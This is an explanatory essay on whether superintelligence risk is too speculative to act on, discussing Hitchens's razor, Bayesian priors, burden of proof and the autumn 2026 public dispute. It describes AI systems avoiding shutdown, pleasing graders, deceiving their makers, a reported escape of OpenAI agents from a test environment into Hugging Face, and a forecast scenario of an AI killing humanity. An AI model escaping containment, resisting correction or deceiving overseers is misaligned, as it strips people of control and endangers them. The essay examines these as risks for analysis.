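# Is the risk from superintelligence too speculative to take seriously? Burden of proof, Hitchens's razor and hypothetical catastrophes

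## What do people mean when they call the risk from superintelligence speculative?

A superintelligence is an AI system, not yet built, that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Researchers and philosophers, notably Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, have warned for years that building one could end in human extinction. Critics have replied for about as long that the warning is speculative. The debate reached a mass audience in the autumn of 2026, when employees and then chief executives of the leading AI companies publicly gave the same warning.

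Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A future in which people survive but never again run their own affairs could therefore count as an existential catastrophe.

### The basic argument

Versions of the argument differ in detail, but most of them go through the same steps:

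1. People can build superintelligent systems.
2. Somebody will build one.
3. The system may have aims its makers did not intend.
4. People may be unable to correct the system or switch it off.
5. The result could be an existential catastrophe.

Defenders of the first step usually point out that the human brain is a physical object and that nothing known to science puts it at the upper limit of intelligence. Machines already beat people in narrow fields such as chess, where IBM's Deep Blue defeated the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The second step rests on money and rivalry. Meta alone expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*).

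The third step comes from the way engineers make modern AI systems. They train a system rather than writing down its aims line by line. The system produces an output, a scoring process grades it, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high grades more likely. If the grades come from customers, the system may learn to help customers, or it may learn to please whoever gives the grades, and the scores can look the same for a long time either way.

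Two considerations support the fourth. First, a system can achieve very little once somebody has switched it off, so a capable system has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever its goal. Second, if AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement, each generation could arrive before people have finished inspecting the last.

There are many scenarios for the fifth step. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with one he finds absurd. It comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the forecast's darker ending, a superintelligent system waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases, ends poverty, covers the land with factories, and in mid-2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people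 are in its way.

The last three steps each contain a "may" or a "could", so the argument concludes only that catastrophe is possible. Two people can accept every step while one puts the chance of catastrophe at one in three and the other at one in a million. Much of the disagreement is about how likely those three steps are.

### Five complaints under one word

Everybody agrees that the risk is speculative in one sense, because it concerns machines that nobody has built. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from the AI company Anthropic set off the dispute of 2026, told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", as International Business Times reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He fears later systems. Critics who use "speculative" as an objection must mean more than "about the future", and they mean at least five different things.

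Some people mean that there is no evidence for it. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport comes closest to this view in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, where he writes, "We have no idea how to create such machines." He adds that nobody knows whether they are possible, and that if they are, building them would first require many key innovations. Evidence that today's systems misbehave would do little to persuade him, because he sees no known route from those systems to a superintelligent one.

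A second complaint is that nobody can test the claims. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen called the position unscientific because it has no testable hypothesis. This is a more serious charge than a lack of evidence, because waiting won't produce evidence for a claim that can't be tested. A new drug also has no evidence behind it before its first trial, but the trial can provide some.

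Others object to the number of uncertain steps in the argument. In *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, Oliver Kornetzke (2026) shares the general worry about AI but complains that people jump from "vastly more intelligent than us" to extermination as if the steps in between were self-evident. He grants, for the sake of argument, an autonomous system with hostile goals that sees humans as a threat, and asks why it would kill them when it could negotiate, deter them, manipulate them, make itself impossible to control or leave the Earth. This is a fair question about extinction, but it is less reassuring about existential risk in the wider sense, because a machine that manipulates everyone and that no one can control might well have taken away humanity's future without killing anybody.

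"Speculative" can also describe the probability estimates. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. Someone can hold this view and still think the danger is real.

The last complaint is that the chance of catastrophe, even if real, is too small to act on. Pinker came close to saying this in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he argued that humanity has limited resources, brainpower and capacity for worry, and cannot devote them to every disaster someone can imagine. But the complaint has no force against people who put the chance above one in ten unless the critic gives some reason to think the true figure is much lower.

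Some of these complaints contradict each other. A critic who holds that nobody can put a number on the risk cannot also call the risk tiny. Likewise, anyone who treats the lack of evidence as a reason to doubt the claim assumes that evidence would have turned up if the claim were true, and so cannot also call the claim untestable. "Speculative" is a convenient word partly because a speaker can switch between complaints without noticing. A reply that answers Andreessen's complaint may not address Newport's.

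### Belief and action

The complaints about lack of evidence, untestable claims, long chains of steps and invented numbers are all reasons to doubt that something is true. The complaint that a chance is too small to act on is a claim about what to do, and it needs different support.

A smoke alarm shows the difference between believing in a danger and acting on it. Suppose that in one household, one alarm in fifty has meant a real fire and the rest have meant burnt toast. If the alarm sounds at three in the morning, the person in bed should not believe that the house is on fire, because on that record the chance is 2 per cent. But she should get up and look, because looking takes two minutes and staying in bed could kill her. It is rational for her to act on a danger that she thinks is probably not there.

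A 2 per cent chance of fire is enough reason for her to look in the kitchen, but not to take an axe to the ceiling or turn a hose on the furniture. The more harm or disruption a response causes, the stronger the case for it has to be. Dismissing a real danger (a false negative) and acting on a danger that isn't real (a false positive) both do harm. A family that runs into the street every time burnt toast sets off the smoke alarm will eventually take the battery out, and then they will have no warning of a real fire.

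The comparison is also too favorable in one respect to the people who warn about superintelligence. The household's figure of one in fifty comes from a record of past alarms, and there is no record of past superintelligences. The example doesn't settle whether a person can reason about action in the same way without such a record, which is one of the hardest points in the dispute.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

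On 8 September 2026 Coxon, who was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, rather than fake, because researchers who see the danger keep working for fear that a competitor will move faster if they stop.

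Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Coxon, who holds much the same belief, resigned and raised the idea of a temporary ban on making models more capable. Hubinger stayed, saying that Anthropic was trying its best.

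Coxon's announcement drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of his shares vesting, and said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. That weakens the suspicion of a marketing stunt, at least in his case, but it does not make him right. Hubinger's two statements also deserve different weights. He is about as good a witness as there could be on whether Anthropic has a plan. His view on whether a machine will kill everyone by 2036 is an informed opinion, and he offered it as a personal one.

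Sceptics criticised this point. An essay in the British magazine *Prospect* observed that the claims were years old and that journalists had hardly asked where they came from, because they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. In the essay, the linguist Emily Bender complained of "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warned that regulators who plan around "a future fantasy" will neglect the AI that already exists. On the other side, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

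Part of the quarrel was over how to interpret an undisputed event. In July 2026, some 700 autonomous agents built by OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform. Khaleej Times reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that Coxon called the attack a "warning shot". Newport blamed negligence, saying that OpenAI had taken a common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and contained it poorly. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind, but not extinction. Although he rejects Coxon's belief, he makes a similar demand for outsiders to intervene, because he thinks the companies' faith in superintelligence makes them careless.

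The argument continued in essays and open letters, including an exchange between Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*. On Sunday 22 November, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". He said that models were clearly going to be able to automate all of AI research, and that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over unconstrained self-improvement. Wang was responding to an announcement by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

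Other mathematicians had not yet verified the proof when Wang wrote. Even if correct, it would mainly support the first step of the argument, that machines can outdo the best human minds. It would not show what those machines would aim for or whether people could correct them. Wang disputed the second step. He called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable, and in a later post he wrote that "this path is not inevitable". Common Dreams reported that the statistician Will Fithian noticed Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or asked a government to do it. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected the premise, writing that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lay in the people who control the software.

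Eight days later the heads of two more companies spoke. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the US government to have the power to halt the development of advanced AI temporarily, and said that his company had put off the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time two weeks before, in the largest such offering in history, and its share price rose by more than 10 per cent that Monday after a slide the week before. A suspicious reader could therefore see the announcement as publicity. But a delay is harder to dismiss that way than an essay would be, because six weeks is a serious disadvantage when, as Amodei noted, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

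Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI followed within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that people should keep building smarter AI but should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to themselves. Even with perfect alignment, they wrote, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". On this view, the third step of the usual argument, about unintended aims, is unnecessary because a gap in ability could be enough for people to lose control. Showing that engineers can give a machine the right aims would answer Hubinger's worry about alignment but would leave Altman and Brockman's worry unanswered.

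## What does Hitchens's razor say, and does it apply here?

Anyone who dismisses the risk from superintelligence for lack of evidence is relying on a rule about unsupported claims. The best-known such rule is Hitchens's razor: "What can be asserted without evidence can also be dismissed without evidence." In philosophy, a razor is a rule for cutting away claims that don't deserve attention. The journalist Christopher Hitchens included this one in *God Is Not Great*, his 2007 book against religion, but the idea is much older and appears in the Latin saying *quod gratis asseritur, gratis negatur* ("what is freely asserted is freely denied").

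Hitchens was writing about miracles. He thought those that believers attribute to an all-powerful god were surprisingly modest, and he added that his rule applies even more strongly when the evidence believers eventually produce is "shoddy and self-interested". Some sceptics are similarly suspicious of warnings from AI companies.

The Latin saying is stronger than the English one because denying a claim means saying it is false, while dismissing it may mean only setting it aside, as a judge dismisses a case that the prosecution has failed to make. Much of the trouble with using the razor against AI risk comes from treating dismissal as denial.

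### The razor, the teapot and the Sagan standard

Two other rules resemble Hitchens's razor. In an essay he wrote in 1952, the philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to see, orbits the Sun between the Earth and Mars. Nobody could prove him wrong, but if he called people presumptuous for doubting the teapot, he wrote, they would rightly think he was talking nonsense. People who make a claim that nobody can check cannot demand that others disprove it.

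The Sagan standard is the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised it in *Broca's Brain* (1979) and in his television series *Cosmos*, where he was discussing visits from extraterrestrials. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had written much the same in 1814. Sagan didn't say how much evidence would be enough, but he did write in the same passage of the book that "the extraordinary should certainly be pursued", so he meant the standard as a test for accepting strange claims, not as a reason to avoid investigating them.

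Suppose a farmer says that aliens landed in his field. If he offers no evidence, Hitchens's razor applies. If he adds that the aliens were invisible and left no trace, his claim can't be disproved, like the claim about Russell's teapot. If he produces a blurred photograph, he has offered some evidence, so the razor no longer applies, but the Sagan standard does, because the photograph is weak evidence for aliens.

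### The rules as arithmetic

Probability theory makes these rules more exact. A claim's prior is the probability that someone gives it before considering a particular piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a symptom appears in 80 per cent of people who have a disease and 8 per cent of people who don't, the symptom has a likelihood ratio of 10. To work out what to believe after seeing the evidence, one turns the prior into odds and multiplies:

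odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If nobody offers any evidence for a claim, its probability stays at its prior. Dismissing the claim then means refusing to raise that probability, not setting it to zero.

What we should believe after dismissing an unsupported claim depends on how likely the claim was to begin with. Suppose a stranger asserts, with no evidence, that he has an even number of coins in his pocket. We should still think the chance is about one in two. If he asserts, again with no evidence, that he keeps a tiger in his kitchen, we should still think he almost certainly doesn't. The razor applies equally to both assertions, but the tiger is harder to believe in because we already know that very few people keep one in their kitchen.

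The Sagan standard follows from the same formula. Suppose a claim has a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999, and new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10. The odds rise to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1 per cent, so the claim is still very probably false even though the evidence was good. Reaching even odds would require a ratio of 999, and reaching 99 per cent certainty would require almost 99,000.

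The next table gives the result for three different starting points.

| Prior | After evidence with a ratio of 10 | After evidence with a ratio of 999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 99% |

Two people can agree completely about the strength of a piece of evidence, handle it correctly, and still reach probabilities of 1 per cent and 53 per cent, because one started at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 10. A critic of AI risk who says "the evidence doesn't convince me" should often say "my prior is low" instead, and then explain where that prior came from.

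Evidence can be extraordinary in this sense and still be dull. In a lottery with ten million tickets, the claim that a particular ticket won starts with a probability of 1 in ten million, yet people believe it as soon as a newspaper prints the number. If the newspaper gets the winning number wrong one time in a thousand, and a mistake could produce any of ten million numbers, the chance of its printing this number by mistake is about 1 in ten billion. That gives a likelihood ratio of about ten billion, far more than enough to outweigh the low starting probability. So people who warn about AI can meet the Sagan standard with unspectacular evidence, as long as that evidence would be very unlikely to turn up if they were wrong.

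It also requires much more evidence for some warnings than for others. Moving from a probability of 1 in 1,000 to "everyone will die" takes overwhelming evidence, while moving to "there is a chance of about 1 in 100" takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. Showing that the evidence falls far short of the first conclusion therefore doesn't show that it falls short of the second.

### Where the prior comes from

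None of the three rules provides a prior, and people's priors for the risk from superintelligence differ widely depending on what they compare it with. Someone who compares it with the many past predictions of the end of the world will start with a low prior, because all of them have been wrong so far, while someone who thinks of what happened to other large animals once humans became cleverer than them will start with a higher one.

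Russell's teapot seems ridiculous partly because of what people know about teapots, as the philosopher Alvin Plantinga pointed out in a 2014 interview with the *New York Times*. He argued that, as far as anyone knows, a teapot could only have got into orbit if some country had launched it. No country with a space programme would waste money that way, and the launch would have been in the news, so there is plenty of evidence against the teapot. The background evidence about superintelligence is different, because several of the richest companies in the world say they are trying to build it, and it is in the news constantly. The teapot's very low prior therefore doesn't simply transfer to superintelligence, though this evidence doesn't show that the companies will succeed, let alone that the result will kill anyone.

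A claim's initial probability also depends on how detailed it is. "A superintelligent system will kill almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030" has to start with a far lower probability than "superintelligent systems will end up doing enormous harm", because it can be wrong in many more ways. A critic who rejects the most elaborate scenario as incredible is right about that scenario, but may have said very little about the broader claim.

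### What counts as evidence

The razor applies only to claims made without evidence, so whether it applies here depends on what counts as evidence. People routinely use at least three kinds besides direct observation. They extend trends, as a town does when it builds a school for children not yet born. They reason by analogy, as doctors do when they test a drug on mice before giving it to people. And they argue from premises their opponents already accept. Some critics count only direct observation, and since nobody has observed a superintelligence, they conclude that there can't be any evidence of the risk.

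Astronomy has good examples of the last kind, one a success and one a failure. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out that an unknown planet could be pulling it off course, and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 an observatory in Berlin looked there and found Neptune within a degree of the spot. Nobody had knowingly seen the planet before that night, but Le Verrier already had evidence for it from the path of Uranus. In 1859 he used the same kind of argument on Mercury, which was also straying, and predicted another planet, called Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist. Einstein showed in 1915 that Mercury strays because Newton's laws are slightly wrong.

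An argument from accepted premises can therefore be evidence, sometimes very strong evidence, but it depends on its premises, and a premise can fail under conditions in which nobody has tested it. The cases for and against AI risk both rely on untested premises about how machines would behave at a level of intelligence that no machine has reached.

Likelihood ratios also help with observations. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Coxon took it as a warning shot and Newport blamed carelessness. They agree about what happened but disagree about how likely such an event would be if superintelligence were not going to cause a catastrophe. Newport thinks a badly contained program with dangerous features will cause trouble either way. If he is right, the event has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind about extinction.

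### How critics make the case

Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay has elements of all three rules. His main argument is that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution shaped them to do so, while AI is not alive and has no such history. He therefore calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" (quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen*, 2023). He also describes AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology" (Andreessen, 2023).

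This is an argument, and it deserves a reply on its merits. Evolution is one way a thing can come to resist its own destruction, but a machine's reason to avoid being switched off comes from having a goal and doesn't depend on its ancestors. Whether people will keep control is the question in dispute. OpenAI owned the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but for a time it did not control them.

Andreessen turns to the burden of proof only after this. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, as published by his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, he asks what would falsify the claim of danger and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. He complains that the only answer he mostly gets is "You can't prove it won't happen!" If his opponents can offer nothing else, Russell's teapot is a complete reply to them, but it doesn't answer anyone who gives reasons for thinking that a catastrophe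 might happen.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a fuller version of the optimists' case. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used a team of three language models to break down what guests said about AI on 463 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. In outline, LeCun's argument against extinction goes like this:

1. Machines with general intelligence will arrive through gradual progress, and not in a single event.
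2. Gradual progress leaves time to develop safety measures.
3. Intelligence does not by itself bring a desire to dominate.
4. Engineers can control what an AI system does through the way they design it.
5. People will improve the safeguards as the systems become more capable, as engineers did with jet engines over several decades.
6. Warnings of extinction assume a sudden leap and a drive to dominate, so they are implausible.

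LeCun is making claims of his own here, some of them bold, rather than using the razor. The language models marked the second step as unstated, along with the assumption that safety in AI will follow the same pattern as safety in other complex technologies. His argument depends heavily on that assumption. Engineers made jet engines safe partly by studying the ones that failed, which they could do because a plane crash leaves other people alive to learn from it. People who fear superintelligence think that there may be nobody left to study its first serious failure. LeCun would have to reply that the early failures will be small, a claim that rests on his first step.

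*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Neil Chilson's review in Reason of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies openly on the Sagan standard and doesn't mention Hitchens's razor. Chilson calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and complains that Yudkowsky and Soares offer "a daisy chain of thought experiments" instead. He reads them as believing both that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligence and that superintelligence will inevitably kill everyone. The Sagan standard is strongest against claims like these, which treat outcomes as certain.

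Chilson's best argument is against Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world. Chilson objects that these are separate abilities. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but can't clear one. If steering is part of what "intelligent" means, then every very intelligent system changes the world by definition, and Yudkowsky and Soares have assumed their conclusion. This is a good objection to the definition, but it would be a good objection to the danger only if companies were building nothing but systems that predict. They are also building systems that act, because customers will pay to have work done.

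Chilson knows this, and replies that the parts of an AI agent that set goals, plan and carry out actions "rely on traditional, interpretable techniques". This would be very reassuring if true, because engineers can read and correct code they wrote themselves. But he gives no evidence in the review, and the claim has become harder to believe as companies have trained the models themselves to plan and use tools.

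He also offers markets as evidence by analogy. They predict and steer, and they have produced enormous prosperity even though nobody fully understands or controls them. A superintelligent system would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that respond to what it does, and some complex systems are impossible to predict efficiently, however clever the predictor. This is a real reason to doubt that any machine could be all-powerful, but a weaker reason to feel safe, because people can't predict complex systems perfectly either and have still driven other species to extinction. The analogy is also imperfect because markets are made of people, who want to stay alive.

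### Does the razor cut both ways?

*Why Hitchens’ Razor is Bad Epistemology*, published in *The Humanist*, accepts the razor as a rough rule that is right often enough, but calls it "garbage" as a strict principle. The philosopher Michael Antony explained one of the main problems in *Where’s The Evidence?* in 2010. Hitchens and his allies held that a belief is rational only if it fits the evidence, but disbelief is also an attitude to a claim, so it has to fit the evidence too. If someone says that there is no god and offers no evidence, others can dismiss that assertion in the same way.

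Antony then rejects the rule that having no good reason to think something exists is itself a good reason to think that it doesn't. In his example, there is no strong evidence that earthworms are conscious, so by this rule people should conclude that they are not. But that would mean the line between conscious and unconscious animals lies somewhere above earthworms, and there is no strong evidence for that either. So by the same rule people should conclude that the line does not lie above them, which would make earthworms conscious.

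The same thing happens with the claim that superintelligence will never come. It means that something will stop every attempt to build one, for as long as people keep trying, and nobody has strong evidence of such an obstacle. A person who disbelieves whatever lacks strong evidence would have to believe both that superintelligence will never come and that nothing will prevent it. The claim that superintelligence will be safe is, like the warning, a prediction about how an unbuilt machine will behave, so anyone who makes it confidently also needs evidence about unbuilt machines.

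The sceptic can reply that she never claimed superintelligence would be safe or would never arrive. She is only declining to believe a claim that others have failed to support, and withholding belief asserts nothing. This position is consistent, and Newport takes it when he says that nobody knows whether such machines are possible, but it is hard to maintain. Someone with no view on whether the danger is real can't also deny it, as Newport does by calling it a fairy tale in his title and Chanda Prescod-Weinstein does by ruling out superintelligence. And "I don't know" is compatible with a fairly high probability, as it is for the coins in the stranger's pocket. Antony would add that suspending judgment also has to fit the evidence, so the sceptic still has to examine it. The razor doesn't settle whether she may do nothing about the danger until someone proves it, because that is a question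 about action.

The theologian Randal Rauser raised two further problems in a 2015 blog post about the razor's "deeply corrosive impact on reasoned discourse". He objected that people tend to use it against positions that do have some evidence behind them. If the evidence is poor, the critic should explain why, but the razor lets him skip that explanation. Rauser also complained that two people who both use the razor can end a discussion by dismissing each other's positions without examining them.

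The podcast study contains an example of how that could happen. Truong and colleagues compared LeCun's argument with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who expects catastrophe, to find the earliest point where the two disagree. LeCun holds that engineers can control AI through design, while Yampolskiy holds that controlling a superintelligence is fundamentally impossible. The language models labelled both premises "factual", but the researchers use that word for anything a speaker states as a given, without justifying it. If each man applies the razor to the other's premise, they dismiss both premises without learning whether engineers can control a superintelligence.

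The same definition casts doubt on one of the study's findings. In arguments about extinction, "factual" premises made up nearly half of what the optimists said, and the researchers suggest that optimists argue "from known and demonstrable facts". The figure can't support that, because the study counts "AI behavior can be controlled through design" as a fact. It measures how often optimists state things flatly. People don't cite sources on a podcast, though, and both LeCun and Yampolskiy have defended their premises at length elsewhere.

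The razor still applies to some claims in this debate. If someone says, without giving reasons, that superintelligence will arrive in March 2029 and kill everyone by the summer, we can dismiss the claim. We can also dismiss an unsupported claim that there is nothing to worry about. But once someone gives reasons, even weak ones, the razor no longer applies, and the dispute is about how strong those reasons are.

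### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Critics can make a better argument from the lack of evidence than the razor gives them. If people look for evidence that would probably turn up if a claim were true, and they don't find it, that counts against the claim.

Suppose a doctor suspects that a new drug gives 1 patient in 100 a dangerous rash. If she gives it to 20 patients and nobody gets the rash, she has learned very little, because there was an 82 per cent chance of that result even if she is right. If she gives it to 1,000 patients and nobody gets the rash, she should drop the idea, because the chance of that result would be about 1 in 23,000 if she were right. Neither trial found a rash, but the larger one is stronger evidence against her suspicion because a rash that common would almost certainly have shown up in it.

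So a critic of AI risk should ask what we would see today if the warning were true. If somebody claimed that every AI system of present-day size would be openly hostile, the experience of millions of chatbot users would show that the claim is false. But most of the people who warn about superintelligence are talking about far more capable systems and would not expect a catastrophe yet, so its absence so far is weak evidence against them, like the result of the trial with 20 patients.

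The same reasoning applies to a reader who finishes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and finds nothing convincing in it, though two of the best-known believers in the danger had a whole book to make their case. If the claim is that the danger is obvious, she should lower her estimate of the risk a lot, because obvious dangers are easy to demonstrate. If the claim is that a future machine would be dangerous for reasons that are hard to demonstrate before anyone builds it, she should lower her estimate much less, because she should expect the book to be inconclusive whether or not the claim is true.

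People who give the warning can't use this to avoid every test, though. If one result of a test would raise the probability of a claim, the opposite result has to lower it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and then tests whether today's systems deceive their makers. She thinks the test has a 60 per cent chance of finding deception if catastrophe is coming, and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. If the test finds deception, her estimate should rise to about 18 per cent. If it doesn't, her estimate should fall to about 6 per cent. She may suspect that a clever system would behave well in order to pass, which is a reason to lower her estimate by less after good behaviour. But good behaviour can't be a reason to raise her estimate unless finding deception would lower it.

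## Who has to prove what?

The burden of proof is the duty to support a claim. It also determines who loses if the evidence, even when weighed correctly, doesn't settle the question. Many critics of AI risk think that people who warn of a catastrophe must prove the danger, while many of the people who warn think that the companies must prove safety. At present neither side can prove its case, so each would win if the other had the burden.

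### The burden in argument, law and medicine

In a debate, the burden of proof falls on whoever makes a claim, which is the idea behind Hitchens's razor. The rule is sensible because anyone can make up a claim in a few seconds that would take other people years to disprove. But treating a claim as false because nobody has proved it, or as true because nobody has disproved it, is a mistake that logicians call the argument from ignorance.

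A criminal court, unlike a debate, has to reach a decision, so it needs a rule for cases in which the jury is unsure. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, because punishing an innocent person is a terrible mistake. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one. A jury should then convict only when guilt is more than ten times as likely as innocence, which is a probability above about 91 per cent.

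A jury that thinks the defendant is 80 per cent likely to be guilty should therefore acquit him. In a civil case about money, a mistake in either direction does roughly the same harm, so the person suing usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders in 1995, and a civil jury held him responsible for the same deaths in 1997. The evidence at the two trials differed somewhat, but even with identical evidence both juries could have been right.

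Emergency doctors don't require proof of a heart attack before testing a patient with chest pain. They test many people who turn out to have indigestion, because the tests do little harm and a missed heart attack can kill.

The maker of a new drug bears the burden of proof. In 1937 an American company dissolved a medicine in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing its safety. More than 100 people died. No law had required a test, and the government could act against the company only because the company had called its product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. Since 1938 drug makers have had to show American regulators that a new drug is safe before they sell it, and since 1962 also that it works. Aircraft manufacturers must likewise show that a new design meets safety rules before airlines can carry passengers in it.

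These rules all assign the burden of proof according to how much harm each kind of error does. Courts try hardest to avoid false convictions, while doctors and drug regulators try hardest to avoid missing dangers. But that caution also does harm. If a regulator requires two more years of trials for a drug that works, some patients will die waiting for it.

### Error in science

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists should also consider the consequences of error. One of her examples is research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. Calling every borderline slide a tumour may cause needless regulation, while calling every one healthy may leave people exposed to a poison, and a pathologist can't work out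 which mistake is worse by examining the slides more closely.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, quotes Douglas drawing this contrast between emergency rooms and courts. She argues that society shouldn't excuse scientists from thinking about the consequences of their mistakes, because it excuses nobody else. For example, the police can charge a reckless driver even if he didn't mean to hurt anyone.

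Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, had argued in 1956 for the opposite view, that scientists should report how probable a claim is and leave other people to decide what to do about it. This is a good rule for beliefs, because the badness of extinction is not evidence that it will happen and so shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the chance. But a scientist who tells the public there is nothing to worry about is doing more than reporting a probability. People will act on what she says, so she should be surer before she says it if a mistake could be disastrous.

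### Big Bang, Low Bar

Price, a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, applies this thinking to AI. His principle is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He thinks public debate neglects this principle partly because it has no slogan as memorable as "correlation is not causation", so he suggests "big bang, low bar".

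For unfamiliar risks, where nobody has a checklist from past accidents, he also advises listening to the experts, if you can tell who they are. He says we shouldn't distrust them because their message is unwelcome, since delivering unwelcome messages is part of their job. And he says to expect people whose interests are at stake to attack the experts' character and motives.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Elastic seals called O-rings kept hot gas inside the shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rockets, feared the seals would fail in the cold. Six months before the launch, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". In January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the launch, he and his colleagues spent hours arguing for a delay. Thiokol's managers agreed at first. NASA officials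 were appalled, and one asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" The managers then overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart after launch the next day, killing its crew of seven.

Boisjoly later told the commission investigating the accident that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove that it wasn't. They had good reasons to expect trouble but no proof, so whether the shuttle flew depended on who had the burden.

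NASA's managers told the commission that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The accident happened on the shuttle's 25th flight. The chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights would be 1 in 4,000 on the managers' figure and about 22 per cent on the engineers'. The accident therefore favoured the engineers' figure, which made a loss that early nearly 900 times as likely. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

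Price admits that AI is different. Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the part they were worried about, while nobody has yet built a superintelligence. NASA also had officials whose job was to weigh the engineers' advice, though they did it badly. No comparable institutions existed for AI in 2023, so Price concludes that the responsibility fell on anyone with influence over the debate, including scientific journals.

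That is why Price criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial called the warnings fearmongering, compared them to a magician's sleight of hand, and suggested that they helped technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation. Price replies that leading researchers such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley had raised the concern, and that the editors had no comparable expertise on the other side. He calls such dismissiveness "little short of reckless" when so much is at stake. He also sees no need to choose between present and future risks, since the same regulators will have to deal with both.

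Price is right that suspicion about motives doesn't show that a warning is false. But the editors were also making a point about limited attention, and he accepts that somebody has to decide where it should go. Editors can consistently think that a danger is real and that other harms deserve more of their journal's pages. They need a better argument if they want to call the warning fearmongering.

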